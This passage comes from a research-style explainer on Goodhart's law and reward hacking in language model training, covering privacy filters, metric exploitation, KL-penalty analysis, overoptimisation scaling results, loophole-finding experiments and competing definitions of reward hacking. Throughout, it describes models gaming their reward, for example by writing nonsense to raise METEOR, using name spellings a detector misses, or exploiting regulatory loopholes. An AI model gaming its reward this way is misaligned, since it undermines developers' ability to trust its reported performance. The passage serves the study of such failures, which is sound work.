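The result still compares well with PAPILLON, an earlier system that rewrites the whole question. PAPILLON sent 18.5% of identifiers, and 76% of its answers passed. Developers who want more privacy can raise the weight on the penalty. Raising it from 5 to 20 cut the share of identifiers sent to 1.2%, though only 79% of answers passed.

Hui and colleagues squared the penalty to discourage large leaks. Without squaring, the system sent more than 80% of the identifiers in 16.2% of the test questions, compared with 1.1% with squaring. This is surprising if both versions used a weight of 5, because the penalty for sending 80% of the identifiers would be 3.2 with squaring and 4 without, so squaring should discourage such leaks less. A lower weight in the unsquared version could explain the result.

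The final test used the same measures of leakage and quality as training. This is less worrying here than for a rewriting model, because the network only chooses where to send each sentence and cannot alter a name to hide it. The leakage measure also counts known identifiers, since Hui and colleagues had GPT-5 add invented names, clinics, dates and record numbers to anonymous medical conversations. But no one tried to identify a patient from the sentences sent to the outside model, and those sentences may contain revealing details that the measure doesn't count.

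### Optimising the instructions instead of the model

Loiseau and colleagues began with a one-line instruction to produce anonymised text. A language model rewrote some texts, an evaluation program scored the results, and the same model used the scores and comments to propose better instructions. The process repeated for up to 1,500 model calls, with 111 texts for trying out instructions and another 111 for choosing between them. The target was the average of a privacy score and a usefulness score.

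The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of three models they tested. The scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Texts | What raises the privacy score | Privacy, before and after | Usefulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | Removing marked names, dates, places and other details | 36.2 → 92.3 | 54.0 → 56.2 |
| Chatbot prompts | Removing explicit identifiers | 82.3 → 98.0 | 72.1 → 79.3 |
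| Celebrity biographies | Preventing an attacker from naming the person in three guesses | 64.0 → 65.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Online comments | Preventing an attacker from inferring an attribute | 12.6 → 22.5 | 92.4 → 94.4 |
| Medical exam cases | Changing the writing style | 3.5 → 24.6 | 58.6 → 45.9 |

Privacy improved most on the court cases, where the score counts specific pieces of text, and much less where an attacker had to infer something. This pattern doesn't hold for every model. Mistral-Small's privacy score on the online comments rose from 6.3 to 38.7, while its usefulness fell from 99.2 to 77.4.

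An edit has to be precise to remove a clue from a comment. One author mentions busy "uni days", which reveals a university education. Qwen's rewrite hid this by replacing the phrase with "weekdays". Two other models wrote "school days" and "academic days", and the attacker still inferred the author's education.

Loiseau and colleagues tested the final instructions on new texts but kept the same measures. When a measure used a language model as attacker or judge, that model was Gemini 2.5 Flash both during optimisation and in the final test. The results therefore don't show whether a different attacker would succeed.

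The measure for court cases has a particularly simple gap. It checks whether each marked piece of text still appears in exactly the same form, so changing "3 October 2002" to "October 3, 2002" would count as removing the date. The optimised instructions for Qwen called for standard placeholders instead, and show no sign of this exploit.

The medical task is more ambiguous. Its stated purpose is to make patients harder to identify, but its privacy score measures only how much the writing style has changed. The optimised instructions for Mistral-Small gave a higher "Privacy Score" as the goal and recommended paraphrasing to raise it. Paraphrasing can hide a doctor's style while leaving a patient's rare combination of symptoms intact. Loiseau and colleagues don't describe this as exploitation, and the instructions for Qwen also included replacing age, gender and location with general terms.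 Still, this case shows that a metric can shape a system's behaviour without any change to the model's weights.

The human study is a more independent check. Seven people from the researchers' organisation rated outputs for 100 biographies and chatbot prompts without knowing which system had written each one. They judged 89% of the optimised Qwen outputs sufficiently anonymous, compared with 52% for a tool that masks detected identifiers. However, they found that only 63% of the Qwen outputs preserved the main content.

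People may also call a biography anonymous because they don't recognise its subject. Qwen's version of the comedian Robin Williams's biography replaced his name, dates and places with placeholders but kept his long list of occupations, his role in a regional comedy renaissance and his reputation for improvisation. Across the automatic test, Gemini still named the right person within three guesses 34.5% of the time.

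## Why stronger optimisation makes a metric less reliable

The storytelling model trained to maximise METEOR got the highest METEOR score in its experiment by writing nonsense, and GRASP's rewrites lost more of their meaning as they became more private. Goodhart's law predicts such results, but it doesn't explain why a score that tracks quality fairly well before training tracks it less well afterwards, or how that decline depends on the strength of the optimisation.

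### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms, which Garrabrant first proposed in a December 2017 blog post. In the paper's basic model, someone cares about a goal but can only observe a metric, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the metric and the goal to collapse.

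Regressional Goodhart can occur whenever a metric equals the goal plus random error, because a very high score then usually comes from both high quality and a lucky error. The highest-scoring of many summaries is probably better than average, but its words also happened to match the reference writer's. For single sentences translated from Chinese, METEOR's correlation with human ratings was 0.33. If the correlation were the same for summaries and the relationship were linear, a summary two standard deviations above average on METEOR would be only about 0.66 standard deviations above average in quality. Similarly, choosing the rewritten note with the fewest flagged names favours both notes that contain fewer names and notes whose names the detector happened to miss.

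This simple kind of noise makes the score too optimistic, but choosing outputs with higher scores still improves quality on average. Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous because optimisation reaches outputs for which the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Matching more of the reference usually means covering more of the facts in ordinary summaries, but not in strings of likely function words. Similarly, a name detector may have high recall on notes with normally spelled names and much lower recall on the odd spellings that a trained filter produces. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional and extremal Goodhart to interpolation and extrapolation respectively, and argues that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up.

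Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a metric's value without changing whatever normally connects it to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters students' test scores, which teaches the students nothing. A writer who understands an article tends to use many of the reference's words, but adding likely words raises the METEOR score without improving understanding. Similarly, a note with few names for the detector to find often reveals little about any particular person. Deleting the names from a detailed note breaks this connection, because the patient's job, town and illness are still there.

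In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the metric. A company that knows its customers compare summarisers by METEOR might tune its product for METEOR in ways that harm them. A clerk who wants to keep a patient's record traceable might spell the patient's name in a way the detector misses.

The adversarial type doesn't describe a trained policy well. The clerk knows about the detector and wants to defeat it, but a policy can learn the same misspelling without that knowledge or intent. Manheim and Garrabrant include a closer case, the cobra effect, in which an incentive changes what an agent pursues. However, their model adds the incentive to goals the agent already has, and a summariser has no obvious equivalent of those goals.

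Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also set the adversarial type aside when they applied these categories to language models, because they thought their GPT-3 models weren't capable enough to manipulate a metric deliberately. They expected that later systems might be, and warned that their results could then no longer hold.

### The policy that a KL penalty favours

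With a KL penalty, it is possible to calculate exactly which policy training favours. For a given article, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy assigns to an output y, r(y) the output's reward, and β the weight of the penalty. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The best possible policy is:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

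The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by the sum over all outputs, Z, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proves this by showing that the quantity being maximised equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution above. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the quantity is highest when the policy matches that distribution exactly.

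The formula multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Two summaries with the same reward therefore keep their original relative odds, even if one is accurate and the other false. If one summary scores higher by Δ, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of exp(Δ/β). A METEOR advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7 when β is 0.05, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.01. Lowering β therefore optimises harder and can quickly make a rare exploit common.

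The formula describes an ideal end point. Real training may stop well before reaching it, and the algorithm can't reinforce an output that the model never produces.

### A worked example with both scores

Suppose developers want a model to summarise case notes without the patient's name, and they reward it for overlap with reference summaries. The reference summaries contain the name, so including it raises the overlap score, which adds 3 points to the reward after scaling. The developers also subtract 4 times a name detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1, from the reward.

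Before training, 10% of the summaries reveal the name. Most of these use a common form that the detector almost always catches, but a few use a rare form that it usually misses.

| Summary | Share before training | Detector score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in a common form | 9.5% | 0.99 | 3 − 3.96 = −0.96 |
| Name in a rare form | 0.5% | 0.20 | 3 − 0.80 = 2.20 |
| No name | 90% | 0 | 0 |

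With β = 1, the formula multiplies the three shares by exp(−0.96) = 0.383, exp(2.20) = 9.03 and exp(0) = 1:

- common form: 0.095 × 0.383 = 0.0364
- rare form: 0.005 × 9.03 = 0.0451
- no name: 0.90 × 1 = 0.9000

These add up to 0.9815. The share of summaries that reveal the name is now (0.0364 + 0.0451) / 0.9815, or 8.3%. The average detector score is (0.99 × 0.0364 + 0.20 × 0.0451) / 0.9815, or 4.6% of its maximum, compared with 9.5% before training. The detector's average has halved, but real leakage has fallen by only about a sixth.

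With β = 0.5, the exponents double. The factor for the common form falls to exp(−1.92) = 0.147, while the factor for the rare form rises to exp(4.40) = 81.5. The three products are 0.0139, 0.4073 and 0.9000, which sum to 1.3212. Real leakage is now 0.4212 / 1.3212, or 31.9%, and the average detector score is (0.0138 + 0.0815) / 1.3212, or 7.2%.

The same calculation for other values of β gives the full pattern.

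| β | Summaries revealing the name | Average detector score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 9.5% | −0.08 |
| 1.5 | 7.4% | 5.5% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 4.6% | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 31.9% | 7.2% | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 97.4% | 19.5% | 2.14 |

As β falls, the average reward keeps rising, but leakage falls at first and then rises steeply, which is known as overoptimisation. The detector's average score gives little warning of this. It is lowest at a β of about 0.8, so developers who chose β to minimise it would end up with more leaks than before training. At β = 0.5, the score is still below its starting value, although three times as many summaries reveal the name.

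The detector hasn't changed, but its average score on summaries that reveal the name falls from 0.95 before training to 0.23 at β = 0.5. The average was high before training because nearly all of these summaries used the common form. A test on the original model's summaries would not reveal this drop.

The detector's blind spot alone would not cause this. Without the 3 points for including the name, the rewards would be −3.96 for the common form and −0.80 for the rare one. At β = 1, the two forms would contribute 0.095 × 0.0191 = 0.0018 and 0.005 × 0.449 = 0.0022. Leakage would be 0.0041 / 0.9041, or about 0.45%, and at β = 0.5 it would fall to about 0.12%. Even a poorly detected name carries some penalty, so stronger optimisation removes it as long as nothing else in the reward favours keeping it. In this example, the rare form's net reward is positive once including the name earns more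 than 0.8 points.

No published experiment appears to train one model on both METEOR and a name detector, so these numbers show only that the failure is possible. The closest work is Shi and colleagues' rewriting model, which combined a penalty for repeated names with a reward for similar meaning.

### When the score leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a more general problem, in which the proxy metric measures only some of the attributes of the world that people value. In their model, the measured and unmeasured attributes compete for limited resources, and an optimiser pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

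One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers use only revenue and engagement as the proxy because these are easier to measure.

Suppose the four attributes start at 2, 4, 6 and 6, and none can fall below zero. The proxy is then 6 and overall utility is 18. If optimisation brings each attribute to 5, the proxy rises to 10 and utility to 20. But the proxy reaches its maximum, about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are both about 7.07 and the other two attributes are zero. Utility is then also about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

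Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this kind of loss is unavoidable under two conditions. First, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. The result applies to any fixed, incomplete proxy and any algorithm that fully optimises it, and utility can fall without limit if an omitted attribute can.

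A privacy filter trained only to avoid flagged names is a simple case, since the reward omits the note's content. METEOR is a less clear case. It doesn't measure accuracy, but a correct figure often takes no more space than a wrong one, so accuracy and word overlap don't always compete. Training on METEOR may therefore leave accuracy to chance instead of driving it to its minimum. Competition is stronger when a summary has a length limit, because a useful detail missing from the reference takes space from words that might match.

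One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. But someone first has to identify those attributes and find a way to hold them constant, and a KL penalty doesn't do this for accuracy.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it covers whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough between updates. If it might waste resources, the safest choice is to switch the system off immediately. AREL, the storytelling method that kept retraining its scorer, used a similar idea, although it had no list of omitted attributes.

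### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as a language model optimises an imperfect score. Instead of using human judges, they treated the "gold" score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true measure of quality.

The gold model supplied 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of these comparisons and served as the proxies. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against each proxy by two separate methods, PPO without a KL penalty and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the model itself doesn't change; it writes n answers and the proxy picks one.

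In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Simple formulas fit the gold score well. They use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

The gold score starts at zero. The constant a reflects how quickly it rises at first, and b how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Each method and proxy has its own constants. The best-of-n score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

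Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger model didn't exploit the proxy faster, though it started from a better score and gained less. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about much larger models.

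Simple noise can't explain these curves, because in the regressional model the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the language model's answers become less like the text the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped being useful.

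*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) includes an answer from a model optimised far past this point. Asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the model named no company and ended up repeating that companies should "ensure compliance and ensure trust and credibility". The answer's proxy reward was 7.1, and its gold reward was −0.9.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold score is itself the output of a reward model, so the experiment doesn't capture any gap between that model and what people want. Real overoptimisation could therefore start earlier or do more damage. Their equations may not fit METEOR, which is a fixed formula rather than a trained network. Still, when Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, human preference for the chosen summaries also peaked early.

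Later research has mostly extended these results and looked for remedies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the same setup and combines several reward models, because enlarging a single one isn't always practical. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the analysis to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

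Gao and colleagues also estimated how much it helps to collect fresh human judgements and retrain the reward model during training, which is the main subject of a later paper, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). If the constants stay the same, dividing a run into k stages raises the final gold score by b × d × log k. Retraining therefore helps most where overoptimisation is worst, but it doesn't remove the loss from ordinary noise.

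### Knowing when to stop

If quality rises before it falls, developers could stop training near the peak. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had roughly the same effect. When they varied its weight, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the model settle sooner, but at a given distance it raised only the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two scores. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

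Finding the peak requires information that the proxy doesn't contain. Karwowski and colleagues worked on early stopping in 2023, as part of research that, according to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), measured how strongly a particular machine-learning system suffers from Goodhart's law. Constrained PPO, a method from the same year, uses a trial run to find the stopping point. In the version used in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), developers first train against the reward model without a KL penalty and plot the results against a gold model to find the reward at which the two scores separate. They then train a new policy to reach that reward while staying as close as possible to its starting point.

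The trial run works only if a gold score is available. In the leakage example, leakage is lowest at a β of about 1.5, but the average reward and the detector's average both keep improving well past that point, so developers would have to read samples from several runs and count the names themselves. They would also have to recount after changing the detector or the reward, because either change could shift the best β.

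### Rare outputs with enormous scores

A KL penalty can fail completely under some conditions. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and study the case where the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but not nearly as rare as in a bell curve.

Suppose the reference policy produces an output with a reward of 1,000 once in a million attempts, and one with a reward of 1,000,000 once in a trillion. Making the first output appear 1% of the time adds about 10 to the average reward and results in a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.08. Making the second appear once in 100,000 attempts also adds about 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. With even rarer and larger rewards, a policy could get the same increase in average reward with almost no KL penalty.

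Such a policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time, so its average utility hardly improves even though its average reward can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. They think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which could still produce some real improvement.

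The result is much better when extreme errors are very rare and the error is independent of true utility. In that case, if utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises it without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the error determines the outcome. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where further optimisation does harm.

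Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They used one to score 30,000 random strings, and the other, Starling, to score random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so better exploits may exist.

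Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, which the favourable theorem seems to rule out if the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and utility aren't independent. The features that inflate an output's score, such as empty repetition, may also make the output worse. In their example, the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of utility, but it is large only for mediocre outputs. The highest scores then come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so strong selection returns average utility to its starting level. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses the problem formally without assuming independence.

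METEOR can't exceed 1, and a name detector gives its best score when it finds no names, so neither can give an output an enormous reward. This rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense, but not ordinary overoptimisation. The leakage example has a maximum reward of 2.2 and a KL penalty, and it still goes wrong because the detector's errors are concentrated on summaries that reveal a name.

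### Loopholes that training found and prompting missed

Training can also lead to exploits that are hard to find by sampling from the original model. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n sampling searches close to the starting model, whereas each reinforcement-learning update builds on the previous one. Once a partial exploit becomes common, the model can produce variations on it that would have been extremely unlikely at the start.

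In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly. They built 72 simulated settings in which a language model proposes plans for doing well under a set of rules. In the social media setting, a plan earns one point per 1,000 views and 20 points for reaching its audience, but loses 10 points if the platform removes the content and 100 if it suspends the account. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, predicts what the plan would do and scores the result. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the researchers' system adds a rule against it.

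One version of the experiment repeatedly prompted the model with the growing list of rules without changing its weights. The other trained the model by reinforcement learning, with the same number of attempts. On the social-media task, repeated prompting reached a maximum score of 720, while reinforcement learning reached about 25 times that.

The advantage was smaller in the broader tests. For 32 of the settings, Liu and colleagues took real regulations, removed amendments that had closed known loopholes, and measured how many of these loopholes each method rediscovered. The table also includes the two groups of invented settings.

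| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules in realistic settings | Invented rules in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search over prompts | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, which often had several interacting loopholes. It had no clear advantage when the researchers had planted a loophole, and simple sampling did better in the fictional worlds. Training seems to help most when finding one loophole leads to others.

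Multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by 20 delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the historical ones. Liu and colleagues also tried KL penalties of five different weights on three sets of regulations, and these made little difference. The model rediscovered between 67% and 73% of the loopholes, compared with 70% without a KL penalty. In these tests, a KL penalty wasn't even an effective form of early stopping, though three sets of regulations and ten rounds of training are too few to show that it would fail elsewhere.

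Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five settings. Scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes. Some later plans scored lower and sounded more compliant but still used the same exploit, because the added rules had blocked particular wordings rather than the method.

The plans were only simulated, and language models judged both their results and whether they matched known loopholes, so the scores don't measure what a plan would achieve on a real platform. People accepted about 90% of the simulator's readings of what a plan would do, and the model couldn't reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. These checks make it less likely that the model was merely exploiting the simulator's biases, but the 25-fold difference comes from a single task whose scoring rules allow very large rewards for views.

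## When a high score counts as exploitation

Liu and colleagues could compare their model's plans with loopholes that lawmakers had already closed. Nobody has a list of known loopholes for METEOR or a name detector, so developers who see a high score need another way to decide whether the model exploited the metric. Researchers have proposed several definitions of exploitation, which differ in how bad the result has to be and what it is compared with.

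### Rewards that can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat the intended objective as a second reward function, the "true" reward. The proxy and the true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

average proxy(π′) > average proxy(π), but average true reward(π′) < average true reward(π)

A change of policy can raise a metric's score and lower true quality even when the metric ranks every output correctly. Suppose a model can write a good, a middling or a bad summary, with true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the metric scores them 1, 0.8 and 0. A policy that writes the good summary 60% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time averages 0.6 on both scales. Switching to a policy that always writes the middling summary raises the average score to 0.8 but lowers the average quality to 0.5.

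Skalse and colleagues prove that, if a policy can mix its actions in any proportions, the only unhackable proxies are those that give every policy the same score and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. In the example, the metric would have to score the middling summary exactly halfway between the other two. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

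For a finite list of policies, however, a less trivial unhackable proxy always exists. For example, a robot might have three equally important rooms to clean, with each policy being a fixed set of rooms that it cleans. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is not, because cleaning only the attic would then score higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and training can shift the probabilities by any amount, so the stricter result applies.

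Nearly every proxy meets this definition, so developers can't use it to decide which metrics to worry about. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The definition also counts policies that training would never find. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if some possible policy scores low on dishwashing but has enormous benefits, such as solving climate change, even though a robot learning to wash dishes won't learn that policy. The definition works best as a warning about a reward function. Researchers still use it, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends it to errors in a simulated environment.

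*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking even more broadly, as any case where the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward of an action. METEOR would meet this definition even before anyone trained a model on it, because it gives the false sentence about the council's budget a score of 0.865.

### Worse than before training

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that could sort real cases. A reward that is simply the opposite of the true one also produces terrible behaviour, but they don't consider this hacking because nobody would have chosen it as a proxy. They also didn't want to count training that merely produces mediocre results. Their definition therefore has two conditions:

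- Across the outputs of a base policy, which here means the reference policy, the proxy has a positive correlation with the true reward.
- The policy that training produces has a lower average true reward than the base policy.

One of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys because the two go together when people drive normally. But cars trained to maximise average speed block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them never get on. The true reward, the negative of total commuting time, fell from −2.28 to −57.38 (in thousands). The same pattern appeared in four other settings, including a language model trained on a small reward model, with a larger one standing in for the true reward.

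The leakage example, in which a summariser learns to use a rare form of a patient's name, shows how the two definitions differ. Suppose the only aim is to keep the name out. Before training, 10% of summaries reveal it. Lowering the KL penalty weight from 1.5 to 1 raises the average reward but also raises leakage from 7.4% to 8.3%, which makes the reward hackable under Skalse's definition. But 8.3% is still better than 10%, so this isn't reward hacking under Laidlaw's definition. At a weight of 0.5, leakage reaches 31.9%, so both definitions apply.

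Laidlaw's definition also leads to a guarantee. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy, and it grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare output becomes common. In the leakage example, r is 0.74. At a penalty weight of 1, the proxy gain is 0.449 and χ² is 0.371, so the true gain is at least (0.449 − 0.409) / 0.741, or 0.054 standard deviations. Leakage must therefore fall by at least 1.6 percentage points, and it falls by 1.7. At a weight of 0.5, the lower bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee a true gain.

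Developers need to know r to use this formula, but r is hard to estimate when the exploit starts out rare. Only 0.5% of the original summaries contain the rare form of the name, so there is a 61% chance that a sample of 100 has none. The correlation will look perfect in a sample without the rare form if it contains some names in the common form.

Laidlaw's definition also depends heavily on the starting point. When Ramamurthy and colleagues trained T5 on CommonGen without an imitation stage, one model strung the required words together without making a sentence. Most people would call this exploitation, but Laidlaw's definition might not, because the original T5 mostly repeated its input and the new outputs may be no worse.

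### Errors in a learned metric

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2023), Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues focus more on where exploitable errors come from. They define "reward gaming" as a model converging on high rewards during training while producing poor text with some undesirable pattern, and they avoid "reward hacking" because that term also covers tampering with the reward signal. They identify three sources of error in metrics learned from human annotations.

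First, mislabelled training data can lead a classifier to reward wrong answers. Pang and colleagues demonstrated this with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. They trained a classifier on a million completed grids, including 500 invalid ones labelled as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on a test set, but it accepted every one of 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid completed 74.7% of puzzles correctly. When a model was trained with the classifier as its reward, about 85% of its answers ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid, even though its average reward was above 0.8.

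A metric can also learn a misleading pattern from correct labels. In a collection of expert-annotated translations, 98.3% of ellipses ("...") were in passages without errors. Pang and colleagues trained a metric on these annotations and used it as the reward for a translation model. More than three quarters of the model's translations then contained an ellipsis. In another run, the model overused the word "conduct", writing that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus.

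The last source is text unlike anything in the metric's training data. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser using a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to its article. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens (words or pieces of words), but more than 90% of the trained model's summaries had two tokens or fewer.

This classification doesn't define how much harm makes something exploitation, but it helps identify a repair, such as correcting labels or annotating the language model's latest outputs. It fits a trained name tagger well. Annotators may have skipped nicknames, the tagger may rely too much on capital letters, or the language model may produce spellings absent from the tagger's training data. METEOR's faults lie in its formula, so relabelling wouldn't fix them.

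### Other reasons for a bad result

A bad output or a surprising score can have other causes.

| What happened | Proxy metric | Intended objective | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Rises | Suffers | The METEOR-trained storyteller writes nonsense |
| Metric error | Wrong for some outputs, with or without training | Need not change | METEOR gives zero to a faithful summary in different words |
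| Failed optimisation | Barely moves or falls | May suffer | CIDEr falls in the storyteller trained on CIDEr |
| Accepted trade-off | Rises | One part suffers, at a price the designers accept | Hui's system reveals more identifiers to get better answers |
| Unclear instruction | Rises | Nobody has specified it | A summary is long, but nobody set a length |

A metric error becomes exploitation when training makes the wrongly scored outputs more common. The Sudoku classifier's mistake would hardly have mattered if people had used it only to check ordinary grids.

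A high score counts as exploitation if the designers would reject the trade-off behind it after seeing the outputs. The reward formula can't show that they accepted the trade-off, because every exploit also follows from the formula. GRASP's designers were satisfied with its vague rewrite of the comment about rent, but someone who needed the original information might not be.

Unclear instructions are harder to separate from exploitation. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) suggests asking of every hack what the designers failed to specify. This helps find repairs, but it would turn almost all exploitation into a specification problem. An instruction is unclear only if a reasonable person could read it as allowing the output. Nobody told the storyteller to avoid nonsense, but its instructions were not unclear, because no reasonable person could have thought nonsense was acceptable.

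### Four disputed cases

The definitions give different answers for some outputs that a summariser or privacy filter might produce. The table shows what each answer depends on.

| Output | Skalse: can such a change raise the score and do harm? | Laidlaw: is the result worse than the reference policy's? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary copies sentences from the article and gains overlap | Yes, if readers need more than an extract | Only if the reference policy's summaries were more useful | Whether an extract is good enough |
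| A summary is true but longer than requested | Yes, even if the harm is slight | Only if the extra length outweighs other improvements | Whether the length is a strict limit |
| A note has no names but still identifies its subject | Yes, if a vaguer note would score lower | Not if the reference policy left the name in | Who must be unable to identify the person |
| A filter deletes nearly everything | Yes, if the lost content was worth more than the protection | Depends on how often the reference policy leaks | How bad a leak is compared with a lost document |

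Copying may be a real improvement. Someone who wants the gist of a news story may be happy with its first three sentences, and copying those scored higher on METEOR than any of Ramamurthy's trained models. But a reader who needs the findings at the end of a long report won't get them from its opening, however accurate that is.

Given the request, the model should almost certainly have written a shorter summary, but how much the extra length matters depends on the summary's use. A news alert fails if it doesn't fit on the screen, while an editor may welcome one more accurate sentence. Skalse and colleagues suggest a version of their definition that ignores differences in true reward below some threshold, which would let developers disregard a few extra words but not a summary too long to use.

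The note about "the only cardiologist in Dunmore" is the hardest case for Laidlaw's definition. If the reference policy left her name in, removing it can't make her easier to identify, so the trained filter does no worse than that policy. But if the reference policy wrote "a doctor in a small town" and training brought back the revealing detail to raise the usefulness score, the same note could count as hacking. Comparing the note with the vaguer version the model could have written is more informative. If the designers wanted to hide her from her neighbours and not just remove her name, the filter has exploited the detector, which checks only for names.

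Suppose a useful document is worth 1, an empty document is worth 0, and leaking a name subtracts 10. If the reference policy always keeps the content and leaks a name in 5% of documents, its average value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A filter that deletes everything does worse, so it counts as hacking under Laidlaw's definition. If the reference policy leaks a name in 20% of documents, its average value is 1 − 2 = −1. The filter then does better and doesn't count as hacking, though it is still useless. Pang's near-empty summaries raise a similar question, since a two-word summary may contain nothing false. They still fail because people wanted summaries that were informative as well as faithful.

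Developers can avoid some disputes about what counts as exploitation by settling the question before training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports of reward hacking state both the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit and whether the behaviour continues after the loophole is closed.

### Whether the model has to know

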